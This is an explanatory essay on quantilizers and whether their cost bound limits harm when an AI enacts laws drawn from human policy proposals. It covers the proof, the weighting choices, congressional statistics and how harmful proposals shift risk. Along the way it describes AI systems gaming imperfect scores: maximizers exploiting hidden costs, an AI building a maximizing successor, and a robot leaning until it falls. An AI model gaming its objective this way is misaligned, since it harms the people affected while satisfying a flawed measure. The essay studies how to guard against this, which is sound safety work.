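# Whether a quantilizer's safety bound holds when it chooses among human policy proposals

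## What a quantilizer is and how its cost bound works

A quantilizer is a decision rule for AI systems that draws options from a distribution its designers have some reason to trust, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction rather than taking the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor introduced the rule in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in California. Her paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* appeared at *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A short proof shows that the harm the rule's score overlooks is, on average, at most a fixed multiple of the harm from a random draw from the trusted distribution.

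Taylor was thinking of AI systems that choose actions, but the same mathematics applies to an AI that chooses laws. Suppose such a system may enact only policies that people have proposed. Its pool then includes carefully drafted bills, symbolic gestures, fringe ideas with almost no supporters, and some proposals that would do serious damage if enacted as written. Whether the proof still protects people depends on exactly what it establishes and on how the designers weight the pool.

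### Why maximizing an imperfect score goes wrong

An AI that chooses among options needs a score for each option's estimated utility. Whether people write the scoring rule or train a system to produce the scores, the scores leave things out. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable strategy would crash the market, the score would not count the crash against that strategy.

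For most options such gaps do little harm, so they are easy to overlook. But an option can reach an extreme score because of what it sacrifices, and a strong optimizer will find that option if it exists. Aggressively optimizing a stand-in score therefore tends to select options for which the score is no longer useful. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later theoretical paper that extends Taylor's rule to sequences of decisions, calls this failure "Extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

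An option's *cost* is the harm that its score misses. Suppose there are a million equally likely options, and all have zero cost except one, which has a cost of 20,000. The average cost is 0.02, and an inspector who tests a thousand options at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. But if the bad option also has the highest score, a maximizer picks it every time and incurs a cost of 20,000. If the bad option were ten times rarer and ten times worse, the average would still be 0.02, but the maximizer's cost would be 200,000. A low average cost therefore doesn't limit the cost a maximizer may incur. The essay *When to use quantilization* makes the same point, that the chosen action may contain unlimited "counterfeit utility".

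An older remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any option above an adequate threshold rather than insisting on the best. MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of this idea. The formality matters because a threshold alone doesn't determine which of the passing options the AI will take. For example, the AI could build a second AI that maximizes, which is a very effective way to clear the threshold. A quantilizer can avoid this if its trusted distribution assigns almost no probability to handing the decision to a maximizer.

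### The rule, step by step

The trusted distribution, called the *base distribution*, gives the probability that each option would come up if nobody optimized anything. In Taylor's main example, each action has the probability that a human would perform it.

1. Give every option its base probability.
2. Rank the options by estimated utility, best first.
3. Go down the ranking and add up the base probabilities until the sum reaches a chosen fraction q. If the last option overshoots, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
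4. Divide every kept probability by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw one option at random with those odds.

The number q is the *quantile size*. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10% and a 0.01-quantilizer from the top 1%. With q = 1, the AI imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the options that have any base probability.

Here is the rule with five options and q = 20%.

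| Option | Estimated utility | Base probability | Probability in the quantilizer's draw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| B | 7 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| C | 6 | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| D | 4 | 35% | 0% | 0 |
| E | 1 | 20% | 0% | 0 |

A and B together use up 15 of the 20 percentage points. C fills the remaining five, so only a sixth of its base probability is included. "The top 20%" therefore means a fifth of the probability, not a fifth of the options. This distinction will matter for policy proposals. If the weighting concentrates probability on a few popular bills, the quantilizer can draw from only a handful of bills, while with equal weights on ten thousand bills, a 1% quantilizer can draw from a hundred.

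The rule is a compromise in which the score steers the AI towards options that work well and the base distribution limits how often it picks options that hardly any human would consider. In MIRI's example, an AI with the goal of curing cancer could reduce cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. That plan might rank highly under a badly specified score, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to adopt it if the base distribution gave it a very low probability.

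### The bound

The last column of the table contains the whole proof. No ratio in it exceeds 5, which is 1/q, and none ever could, because the only step that raises a probability is the division by q. Write b(a) for the base probability of an option a, d(a) for its probability in the quantilizer's draw, and c(a) for its cost. Then for every option

d(a) ≤ b(a) / q.

Multiply both sides by c(a), which preserves the inequality because costs are never negative, and add up over all options:

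Σ d(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) c(a).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most the expected cost of a random draw from the base distribution, divided by q. If the random draw has an expected cost of 0.02, the bound is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 when q = 1% and 0.2 when q = 10%.

In the earlier example of a million options with one disaster among them, the maximizer's cost was 20,000. A 1% quantilizer raises the disaster's probability from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand, so its expected cost is at most 2, as the formula gives. If the disaster were ten times rarer and ten times worse, the bound would still be 2. The bound holds even if nobody knows which option is the disaster or why it is bad.

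The figure of 2 is a ceiling and often far above the true value. In the table, suppose that only B has a hidden cost, of 1. The base cost is then 0.10 and the quantilizer's is 0.50, exactly five times as much, so the bound is tight. Move the cost to D and the base cost becomes 0.35 while the quantilizer's drops to zero. The full factor of 1/q appears only when all the hidden cost sits among the options that the AI scores highest. If score and cost have nothing to do with each other, quantilizing costs about as much as drawing at random. The bound covers the worst case because the designers cannot tell which of these situations they are in. (Extremal Goodhart gives some reason to fear the first.)

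The bound also limits an average. An expected cost of 2 may mean a steady loss of about 2, or a one in a hundred chance of losing 200. A government that enacts a single constitution should interpret the same expected cost differently from one that passes five hundred minor regulations a year. MIRI's announcement warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the same kind of decision recurs.

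### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected estimated utility of any rule that keeps the AI's expected cost to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. The proof assumes that the designers know only that this cost is never negative.

A ceiling on expected cost that holds for every conceivable cost must hold for a cost that falls entirely on one option. In that case, the AI's expected cost divided by the base distribution's equals the AI's probability of choosing that option divided by the option's base probability. This ratio can be at most 1/q, so the AI can give each option at most 1/q times its base probability. To get the highest expected score under these caps, the AI fills the best option to its cap, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is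 the quantilizer. Any other rule leaves some better option below its cap while giving probability to a worse one, so shifting probability from the worse option to the better one would raise the expected score without breaking a cap.

The argument also rules out some alternatives. An AI could maximize a mixed score, based partly on estimated utility and partly on closeness to what humans usually do. But *When to use quantilization* points out that such an AI still tends to settle on one fixed action, which may carry all the hidden cost. Schemes that alternate between imitating people and optimizing have much the same problem. The protection comes from spreading the choice over many options, none of them much more likely than it was in the base distribution. A rule that can pick an option with zero base probability has no bound at all, because any finite multiple of zero is still zero.

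The optimality result is more useful the less the designers know about the hidden cost. According to a commenter on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers*, it applies when it is easy to specify a policy known to be safe, but hard to specify anything about the cost except that it is never negative. Designers who know more can do better. If they were sure that no option could have a hidden cost above some modest amount, they could let the AI always take the top-scoring option and subtract that amount from the score, a case that *When to use quantilization* also works through. It is hard to see who could vouch for such a limit for legislation in general.

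The theorem leaves the choice of q open. A smaller q gives a higher expected score but a weaker guarantee. The essay balances the two using the value that the AI is guaranteed to deliver on average, which is the expected estimated utility minus (base cost / q). Suppose that score and cost are on the same scale, that the base cost is 0.02, and that the expected score is 1 for a random draw, 3 for the top 10% and 4 for the top 1%. The guaranteed values are then 0.98, 2.8 and 2, so the 10% quantilizer is the best of the three. Moving from 10% to 1% raises the expected score by 1 but raises the cost bound by 1.8. When the scores are nearly flat, plain imitation is best because optimizing adds risk and hardly any benefit.

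### A governing AI with a pool of human proposals

There is already formal research on AI that governs and the guarantees it would need. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) observe that a parliament setting tax rates and public spending cannot absorb all the relevant economic data, let alone the pleas of millions of people, whereas an autonomous system might. They argue that testing such a system for bad behaviour after the fact is not enough, because a single bad decision could outweigh everything gained by using it. A society would want proof in advance, as it would from a human ruler with hidden motives and no track record.

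Berdoz and Wattenhofer's own proof relies on a world model, a system that estimates how likely each next state of society is, given the current state and an action. If the model is accurate enough, a policy exists that comes within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable social welfare. The accuracy condition is severe. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the model and reality. For a tolerance of a tenth of the welfare range and a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the divergence must stay below about 0.0000001 for every state and every action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge the practical difficulty and also offer a weaker notion, a safeguard that blocks any action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy could not recover a satisfactory outcome, though this also relies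 on knowing what actions lead to.

A quantilizer's cost bound holds even if its estimated utility is badly wrong. Its safety depends instead on the base distribution. A government could use the policies that people have already proposed in bills, petitions, party programmes and ballot initiatives. No author appears to have suggested this, and the literature considers human actions or human answers instead. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes the base distribution as marking out the domain where the score is well-behaved, and gives human choices as an example. *Explained simply quantilizers* relays a suggestion to ask many people to solve the task and train an AI to generate the sort of thing they would do.

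The nearest precedent, *The AI, the best human advisor*, concerns advice rather than legislation. It imagines an AI in a sealed box together with a software emulation of a human brain. The operators want advice that will earn them ten million dollars within a year. If the AI sends nothing, the emulated person's own advice goes out, with perhaps one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The AI may send only a message that the emulated person had at least a 0.01% chance of writing. So the operators get roughly the best advice a human could give, and the scheme is safe to the extent that a human would almost never write anything catastrophic. To reduce the risk, the operators can choose someone sensible, instruct that person to avoid crazy schemes, and allow only three weeks of subjective time, too short for the person's thinking to drift far. A nation's policy proposals come from people nobody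 has vetted in this way, and some of those people intend what their opponents would count as harm.

For the policy case, then, the options are proposals as their authors wrote them, and the AI may not draft its own or amend what it finds. This restriction is essential. An amended bill is a new option that nobody proposed, its base probability is zero, and the guarantee does not reach it. The AI scores the pool, keeps the top q and enacts what it draws. The designers still have to decide how likely each proposal is before any optimization, and four answers suggest themselves:

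- *Equal weighting* gives every proposal in the pool the same probability, whoever wrote it.
- *Sponsor support* makes a proposal's probability proportional to the number of legislators, or other recognized backers, who have put their names to it.
- *Likelihood of passage* makes it proportional to the estimated chance that the proposal would become law through the ordinary process.
- *Public approval* makes it proportional to the share of the public that favours the proposal.

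### A valid bound and a useful one

The inequality holds under all four weightings, and would hold under any other, because the proof assumes nothing about where the base distribution came from. This makes the guarantee robust, but it also means that the guarantee does little to show that a particular quantilizer is safe. Suppose every proposal in the pool would do hidden harm of 50. The base cost is then 50, and the bound for a 1% quantilizer is 5,000. The quantilizer's expected cost is also 50, so the bound holds, but it isn't useful.

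The bound's usefulness depends on the base cost, which is the average hidden cost of a random proposal. If a society would tolerate an expected hidden cost of 1 per decision, the bound guarantees that a 10% quantilizer is acceptable when the base cost is at most 0.1. For a 1% quantilizer, the limit is 0.01. The harder the AI optimizes, the less harmful the average proposal must be for the guarantee to hold. MIRI makes the general point in its announcement, warning that the method is no magic bullet and depends strongly on how the designers specify the distribution.

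The weighting affects the bound only through the base cost, but it can change that cost greatly even when the set of proposals stays the same. Consider a thousand proposals, of which one has a hidden cost of 100 and the rest have none. Under equal weighting, the base cost is 0.1 and the 1% bound is 10. If the harmful proposal has almost no backers and a support-based weighting gives it one chance in a hundred thousand, the bound falls to 0.1. If it is popular and the weighting gives it 5%, the bound rises to 500, which is five times the worst possible cost and therefore rules out nothing. Weighting by support thus gives more protection than equal weighting when few people like the harmful proposals, but less when many do.

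The bound compares the AI with a lottery in which every proposal goes into an urn, some with more tickets than others, and the one drawn becomes law. It limits the quantilizer's expected harm to a multiple of the lottery's. A society that considers the lottery tolerably safe can therefore let a quantilizer improve on it with a known limit on the risk, but the bound offers little reassurance if the lottery itself would be appalling. Taylor's preferred base distribution, the things that humans ordinarily do, has an advantage here because people do them every day and the world has some record of the results. Most policy proposals never take effect, and the ones that do have first passed through committees, votes and courts, so there is no comparable record of what happens when a government enacts proposals by lot.

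## What the bound needs from a randomly drawn proposal

A society might tolerate a lottery over its policy proposals because, on average, the good laws would make up for the bad ones. A tolerable average is not enough for the quantilizer's bound, because the AI can keep the lottery's harm and lose its benefits. The society also needs evidence about what randomly drawn proposals would do.

### Hidden benefits do not offset hidden harm

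Taylor raised the first difficulty herself. Small causes can have large and distant consequences, so many ordinary actions may turn out either very good or very bad. A random ordinary action would then have a high expected cost, which nobody would notice because an equally high expected benefit cancels it. A quantilizer may keep most of that cost but not the benefit. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

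The difficulty comes from the definition of cost. One of Taylor's definitions is the amount by which an option leaves things worse than doing nothing, or zero if it leaves them better. A proposal with large hidden benefits therefore has a cost of zero, and its benefits cannot offset another proposal's harm.

Suppose the AI scores a pool of 1,000 equally weighted proposals by their effect on economic growth over the next ten years. A hundred of them would allow building on flood plains, and each of these would raise growth now but do a hidden harm of 10 when the floods come. Another hundred would pay for flood defences, and each of these would cost money now but have a hidden benefit of 10. The other 800 have no hidden effects, so the expected hidden effect of a random draw is zero.

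However, the score favours the building proposals and penalizes the defences. If the building proposals take the top hundred places, a 10% quantilizer draws only from them, and its expected hidden harm is 10. Putting the net figure of zero into the bound would wrongly predict no harm. The correct figure is 1, a tenth of 10, and dividing it by 10% gives a bound of 10, which equals the quantilizer's expected hidden harm.

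Legislatures probably produce this kind of cancellation all the time. One party files a bill to raise a tax and the other files one to cut it, or one member wants to ban what another wants to subsidize. The average effect of such a pool can be close to zero even if nearly every bill in it would do harm.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which rule gives the best guarantee under different assumptions about hidden effects. He split an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the AI can see, and an implicit reward, which it cannot. He assumed that the implicit reward averages at least −k over human demonstrations, for some known k.

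| What the designers know about hidden effects | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| They are never beneficial, or their benefits have a known limit | Quantilizer |
| Their harm has a known limit, but their benefits do not | Top-scoring option or plain random draw |
| Neither has a limit | Plain random draw |

If hidden effects can only be bad, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q, the bound from the previous section. If hidden benefits of up to c are possible, this limit rises by c(1 − q)/q, because benefits could offset a great deal of harm in the average. With k = 0.02 and q = 1%, the limit is 2 without hidden benefits and 101 with benefits of up to 1, since a net average effect of −0.02 could then include much more harm. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, every rule except a plain random draw can do arbitrarily badly.

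Laws can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. The designers can still use the bound if they know the pool's gross harm, meaning its average harm counting good proposals as zero harm. The proof then works as before, but it doesn't guarantee that the lottery's hidden benefits will survive. In the flood example, knowing the gross harm gives a bound of 10, whereas knowing only that the average net harm is zero and that no benefit exceeds 10 gives a bound of 90.

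Quantilizers can also do well without a theoretical guarantee. Carey tested them on three simple games, using human play as the base distribution. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep it moving. An AI that maximized the reward leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games, including the two where hidden effects ran in both directions. Compared with plain imitation, the 1% quantilizer did much better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including the only one with a guarantee. The experiments were small, and the human players were trying to play properly, which one cannot assume about everyone who proposes a law.

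### Actions have results, but most proposals have none

Carey calls his assumption about the average "k-adequate demonstration". The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then show it by example. Someone training a robot to cook might forget to tell it not to set fire to the kitchen. If the trainer's own cooking almost never starts a fire, the demonstrations supply the missing instruction.

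A policy proposal, unlike an action, shows only that somebody was willing to put it forward. Because it is never enacted, it may still contain a mistake that would have become obvious within a month of taking effect.

The US Congress publishes figures that show how rarely it does. Each Congress lasts two years, divided into two sessions.

| | 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) | 119th Congress (January 2025 to August 2026) |
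|---|---|---|
| Bills and joint resolutions introduced | 16,554 | 15,983 |
| Other resolutions introduced | 2,752 | 2,505 |
| All measures introduced | 19,306 | 18,488 |
| Public laws enacted | 274 | 102 |
| Laws as a share of bills and joint resolutions | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The numbers of measures introduced are sums from four official tables: the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) for 2023, its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) for 2024, its *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) for 2025, and its *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) for the first eight months of 2026. The counts of laws come from the National Archives. Its *118th Congress* pages list 34 laws for the first session and 240 for the second. Its *119th Congress* page lists 72 for that Congress's first session, and its *Public Laws* page lists another 30 up to the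 end of August 2026, for a total of 102. By 3 November the total was 138. The 119th Congress's share may well rise before it ends in January 2027, since Congress tends to pass most of its laws in the second year.

Published counts differ from these, sometimes by a lot, partly because they treat resolutions differently. Only bills and joint resolutions can become law. Concurrent and simple resolutions express an opinion, such as congratulating the Philadelphia Eagles on winning the Super Bowl, or settle a chamber's own business. *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024) uses data from the tracking site GovTrack and gives 10,762 measures introduced in 2023, while the official count is 12,185. The difference is close to the number of simple resolutions that year, 1,463, so GovTrack's figure presumably excludes them.

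Counts of enacted bills differ mainly because Congress folds many bills into larger ones. In December 2024, congressional leaders put measures on health care, investment in China and a football stadium into a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)*, an opinion piece from GovTrack, counts 61 bills enacted in 2025, or 196 when it includes those inside other bills. That year's defence bill alone contained 40.

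The official table for 2023 shows 63 public bills enacted, but the list of laws printed with it has 34 entries, the same number as the National Archives has. For 2024, the two sources differ by three laws. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture much. Even by GovTrack's generous count, fewer than 2% of the bills and joint resolutions introduced in 2025 had taken effect by the end of the year.

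### Why people propose laws that they do not expect to pass

A low success rate matters more because many proposals are not sincere attempts at a workable law. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew described members of Congress as people who want above all to win re-election. One way they try to win it is "position taking", making public statements that will please voters or interest groups. Those groups reward the statement whether or not anything happens afterwards.

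A bill is a convenient way to make such a statement, and filing one takes little effort. On 5 November 2026, the House of Representatives met for two minutes and its members introduced seven bills, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026). Members know the practice can look bad. Summer Lee, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, told the Pittsburgh news site TribLive that she was "not one to introduce bills just for the sake of introducing them". None of the 17 measures she had introduced in the 119th Congress had left committee.

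A legislator who files a bill for show has little reason to work out its effects and may prefer an extreme version because it makes the point more clearly. The fact that a human proposed such a bill is poor evidence that a human would want to live under it. This is a serious problem for a quantilizer, which relies on the base distribution for judgement that the score lacks.

Sponsors who do want their bills to pass also write them with later stages in mind. They may ask for more than they expect to get, so they have something to concede, or leave a hard question for the committee. Committees do change texts. Seven of the nine bills that House committees reported that same day in November came with an amendment. But most proposals never get that far, and in the 118th Congress committees reported only about 1,600 of 19,306 measures, or 8%.

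Presidents and courts provide further checks. The president vetoed 13 measures during the 118th Congress, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. All nine vetoes in 2023 were of joint resolutions, eight of which would have cancelled a federal agency's rule. A legislator can vote for such a measure to please supporters, knowing it will not become law. A bill's sponsor can likewise leave a constitutional doubt for judges to settle.

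An AI that drew a proposal and put it into force at once would skip all of these stages. The designers could restore some of them, with different consequences for the bound:

- A veto that leaves existing law in place is safe, because doing nothing has a cost of zero. It can only reduce the expected cost.
- A veto followed by another draw weakens the bound. If the first draw has a probability v of meeting a veto, and the AI keeps drawing until something survives, the multiple rises from 1/q to at most 1/(q(1 − v)). With half of all draws vetoed, it doubles.
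- Amendment, as before, takes the proposal outside the bound altogether.

People who draft bills also assume that the rest of the law will stay roughly as it is. One bill might close a public insurance scheme because private insurers can take over, while another bans private insurers because the public scheme exists. Either might be tolerable alone, but together they would leave people without insurance. A 10% quantilizer makes either bill at most ten times likelier than a random draw would, but if it makes two separate decisions, it can make the pair a hundred times likelier. Taylor showed that the original multiple of 1/q still holds over repeated decisions if their harms add up. She warned that it can be dangerous to assume they do, because nearly all the harm might come from the combination.

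### Why enacted laws cannot stand in for the rest

The obvious way to estimate the cost of a random proposal is to study the proposals that became law, since only their costs can be observed. They are not a random sample, but statisticians usually correct for this by weighting each case by one over its chance of being enacted. If a certain type of bill has a 2% chance of enactment, each one that passes counts as fifty.

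Write b(a) for a proposal's base probability and c(a) for its cost, as before, and e(a) for its chance of enactment. The estimate of the base cost is then

Σ b(a) c(a) / e(a), added up over the enacted proposals only.

On average this equals the true base cost if e(a) is known and is above zero for every proposal in the pool that could have a cost, but a tiny e(a) causes problems.

Suppose ten of 1,000 equally weighted proposals have a cost of 100 each and the rest have none, so the base cost is 1. Each year, a legislature enacts 2% of the harmless proposals, but each harmful one has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. In about 9,999 years out of 10,000, no harmful proposal passes and the estimate is zero. In the remaining year, one passes and the estimate is 0.001 × 100 × 100,000 = 10,000. The average over all those years is 1, as the theory predicts, but no single year's estimate is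 close to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the chance of enactment. For a fringe proposal, no data could distinguish one chance in 100,000 from one in a million, a difference that would change the estimate tenfold. If a proposal has no chance, for instance because no committee chair would take it up, the method has nothing to reweight.

This gap can cover a whole subject. Members of the 118th Congress introduced 300 bills related to wildfires, and according to the emergency services site FireRescue1, 30 of them passed the House but none became law. Some of their provisions may have passed inside other bills. An analyst could not learn from that Congress's record what a typical wildfire bill does, under any weighting of the data.

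Legislatures reject some bills because they would do harm, which suggests that enacted laws are safer than the pool of proposals as a whole. But legislatures also drop harmless and useful bills for lack of time or because the wrong party proposed them, so the size of the error from looking only at enacted laws is unknown. The size matters because the bound multiplies the base cost, and any error in estimating it, by 10 or 100.

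A statistical model could predict the costs of unenacted bills from those of enacted bills with similar features. That would be reasonable for a slightly different version of an existing tax credit. But for a proposal unlike anything ever enacted, the model would be extrapolating beyond its data, and its predictions would be no more trustworthy than the AI's own score. A quantilizer uses a base distribution to avoid depending on such predictions.

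### Substitutes for a track record

Official cost estimates are one possible substitute. The Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that serves Congress, prepares one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, but most bills in the pool never get that far. The estimates also deal mainly with the federal budget. In its review of 2025, GovTrack described a two-page bill cutting foreign aid that it said could cause a million deaths worldwide. Whether or not that figure is right, a budget estimate would record such a bill as a saving.

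A more basic objection to relying on published estimates is that the designers should include any good estimate in the score, and the harm it identifies is then no longer hidden. Better estimates can therefore reduce the base cost, but they don't measure the cost that remains.

Expert ratings are more promising than enacted laws because the designers can choose which proposals the experts see. If the designers sample the pool at random, using the same weighting as the quantilizer, they can include proposals that no legislature would pass. Enacted laws are uninformative because they leave those proposals out.

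Showing that harmful proposals are rare enough is possible but takes a large sample. If experts read 3,000 randomly drawn proposals and correctly find none of them harmful, the designers can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 0.1%. If a harmful proposal has a cost of 100 and the others have none, the expected cost of a randomly drawn proposal is then below 0.1. That is low enough for a 10% quantilizer in a society that would tolerate an expected cost of 1. A 1% quantilizer would need a sample ten times as large, so the experts would have to read 30,000 proposals, more than the 118th Congress produced.

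All of this assumes that experts recognize harm when they read it. If they miss half of the harmful proposals, whatever the type of harm, the limit on the harmful share only doubles, to 0.2%, and the designers can allow for that. But the mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread, because experts will tend to miss harm that is hard to foresee, and an AI trained on expert judgement will miss the same harm. If the panel found no harm, that would then be very weak evidence that proposals with hidden harm are rare. The designers could reduce this overlap by choosing experts whose judgements weren't used to train the AI, and by paying some of them to argue that each sampled proposal is dangerous.

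Experience elsewhere can supply some of the missing evidence. A bill with no chance in Washington may already be law in a US state or another country, where its results can be observed. This evidence is most useful for ordinary policies that many places have tried and least useful for proposals that every government has refused to adopt. One such untested proposal could account for most of the pool's expected harm.

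The designers could also run the lottery on a small scale, for example by letting a few willing towns enact randomly drawn local proposals for a year. Unlike the other substitutes, this would provide evidence from people living under the results, as human actions do. It could not reveal harm that takes longer than a year to appear or that arises only at national scale, and the towns would have to accept the risk that the trial was meant to measure.

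## How a small share of harmful proposals changes the bound

Suppose experts or trial towns did establish that only one proposal in 500 is harmful. An AI drawing from the top 1% of the pool might still enact a harmful proposal one time in five, or almost never, depending on where the harmful proposals fall in its ranking.

### From the harmful share to the chance of a harmful law

Divide the pool into acceptable and harmful proposals. Write h for the harmful share, which is the probability that a single draw from the base distribution is a harmful proposal. Write r for the fraction of that probability that lies within the top q of the ranking. The top q then contains harmful proposals with a combined base probability of h × r. Since the quantilizer divides every probability it keeps by q,

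chance of a harmful draw = h × r / q.

Dividing by h gives the over-representation factor, r/q, which is how many times more likely a harmful proposal is in the quantilizer's draw than in the base distribution. It is at most 1/q, the same limit as for a single proposal.

If 20 of 10,000 equally weighted proposals are harmful, h is 0.2%. A 1% quantilizer draws from the top 100.

- If all 20 harmful proposals reach the top 100, r is 1 and the chance of a harmful draw is 0.2% / 1% = 20%.
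- If rank has nothing to do with harm, about 1% of the harmful proposals reach the top 1%. The chance is then 0.2%, the same as in a lottery.
- If the AI recognizes the harm and scores the proposals accordingly, r is close to zero and so is the chance.

A 10% quantilizer draws from the top 1,000, so its worst case is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

| Chance of a harmful draw | Random draw | 10% quantilizer | 1% quantilizer | Maximizer |
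|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals rank highest | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Rank is unrelated to harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The AI recognizes the harm | 0.2% | near zero | near zero | near zero |

Quantilizing is safer than maximizing only in the top row. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about AI systems that observe a false reward in some situations. It argues that choosing at random among the high-scoring options would achieve nothing if the false rewards were scattered at random, but helps when they coincide with the options the AI prefers, as in the examples that motivated the study.

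A real pool would probably fall between these cases. If the AI recognizes the harm in 15 of the 20 proposals and the other five reach the top 100, the chance of a harmful draw is 5%. Improving the score lowers this risk in proportion to the number of harmful proposals it keeps out of the top 100.

An AI may well give hundreds of similar bills the same score, so the quantilizer needs a rule for ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a theoretical paper on why many decision rules favour gaining power, defines the quantilizer so that tied options share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose 60 proposals score above the cutoff and 80 tie for the last 40 places in the top 100. Each of the 80 is then half as likely to be drawn as each of the 60. If ten of the 80 are harmful and none of the 60 is, the ten count as five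 of the 100 places, and the chance of drawing a harmful proposal is 5%. Breaking ties by another rule, such as the order of filing, could make that chance anything from zero to 10%.

### How small q can safely be

In the worst case, the chance of drawing a harmful proposal is h / q, so a society that would tolerate a 1% chance needs q to be at least 100 times h. If 20 of 10,000 proposals are harmful, the quantilizer must draw from at least the top 20%. A 1% quantilizer would meet the same limit only if no more than one proposal in 10,000 were harmful. When q is as small as h, the bound is 100%, so every draw could be harmful.

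The designers might get no warning as they approach that point. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems facing AI systems that are part of the world they act on, says that reducing the quantile size seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. If the 20 harmful proposals have the highest scores, reducing q from 10% to 1% and then to 0.2% raises the chance of a harmful draw from 2% to 20% and then to 100%, while the expected score improves at each step.

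Reducing q can also make the AI safer. If the harmful proposals rank 81st to 100th, a 1% quantilizer has a 20% chance of drawing one, and a 0.8% quantilizer has no chance of doing so. But designers would need to know which proposals are harmful to choose q this way, and if they knew that, they could remove those proposals.

Everitt and colleagues derive a way to choose the threshold from the harmful share alone. In their model, every option has a reward between 0 and 1, and an option with a false reward may have a true reward of zero. The AI picks at random among all options that appear to score above the threshold. A higher threshold gives more reward if the chosen option's reward is real, but it leaves fewer such options to pick from. They assume that high rewards are fairly common, with at least a tenth of the options scoring 0.9 or more, at least a fifth scoring 0.8 or more, and so on.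 The best guarantee then comes from a threshold of 1 minus the square root of the false share. If 0.1% of options are false, the threshold is about 0.97, and the AI loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward on average.

Under this rule, the AI would draw from roughly the top 4.5% of the 10,000 proposals, with a worst-case chance of harm of 4.5%. However, in this model the worst outcome is that the AI gains nothing. A harmful law can do much more damage than a good law does good, so a legislature would need a considerably larger q.

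The number of harmful proposals also depends on how many of them exploit the same gap in the score. Everitt and colleagues show that drawing at random from the best plans fails if they all collect reward from the same faulty source, since every draw then leads to that source. Suppose the AI's score omits debts that the government owes through separate companies, and a hundred proposals from different sponsors move spending into such companies. They could fill the top 1% of a 10,000-proposal pool, and a 1% quantilizer would then always enact one. Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to draw from plans that get their reward from different sources, but they describe their method as purely theoretical. For legislation, the AI could group proposals by what earns them their scores and limit how many come from each group. That rule would differ from quantilization, so the limit of 1/q would need a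 new proof.

### How rare disasters dominate the expected cost

The chance of a harmful draw treats all harmful proposals alike, whereas the cost bound also depends on how bad they are. The base cost is the sum of two terms:

base cost = (1 − h) × average cost of an acceptable proposal + h × average cost of a harmful one.

A few proposals can account for nearly all of the base cost, which is the average hidden cost across the pool. Suppose the 9,980 acceptable proposals have a hidden cost of 0.01 each, 19 of the harmful ones have a cost of 10 each, and the last one has a cost of 10,000. The base cost is about 1.03, and the last proposal contributes 1 of that. Removing it would cut the base cost to 0.03 and leave the harmful share almost unchanged, whereas removing the other 19 would reduce the harmful share from 0.2% to 0.01% but the base cost by less than 2%.

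A low share of harmful proposals is weak evidence of a low base cost, and random inspection does not help much. Experts who inspected 3,000 random draws would have a 74% chance of never seeing the disaster. If they did see it but only counted harmful proposals, they would count it the same as any other. They would need to estimate how bad each harmful proposal is and search deliberately for the worst ones instead of relying on a random sample.

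A quantilizer at least limits the probability of each proposal separately. At q = 1%, the probability that it enacts the disaster is at most 1%. That is still an expected cost of 100, but other common methods for keeping an AI close to trusted behaviour lack even this limit. Developers of language models usually train the model to earn a high reward while penalizing its overall divergence from a trusted model. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) warns that, under this method, an AI whose reward differs even rarely from what its designers want can end up in very bad situations.

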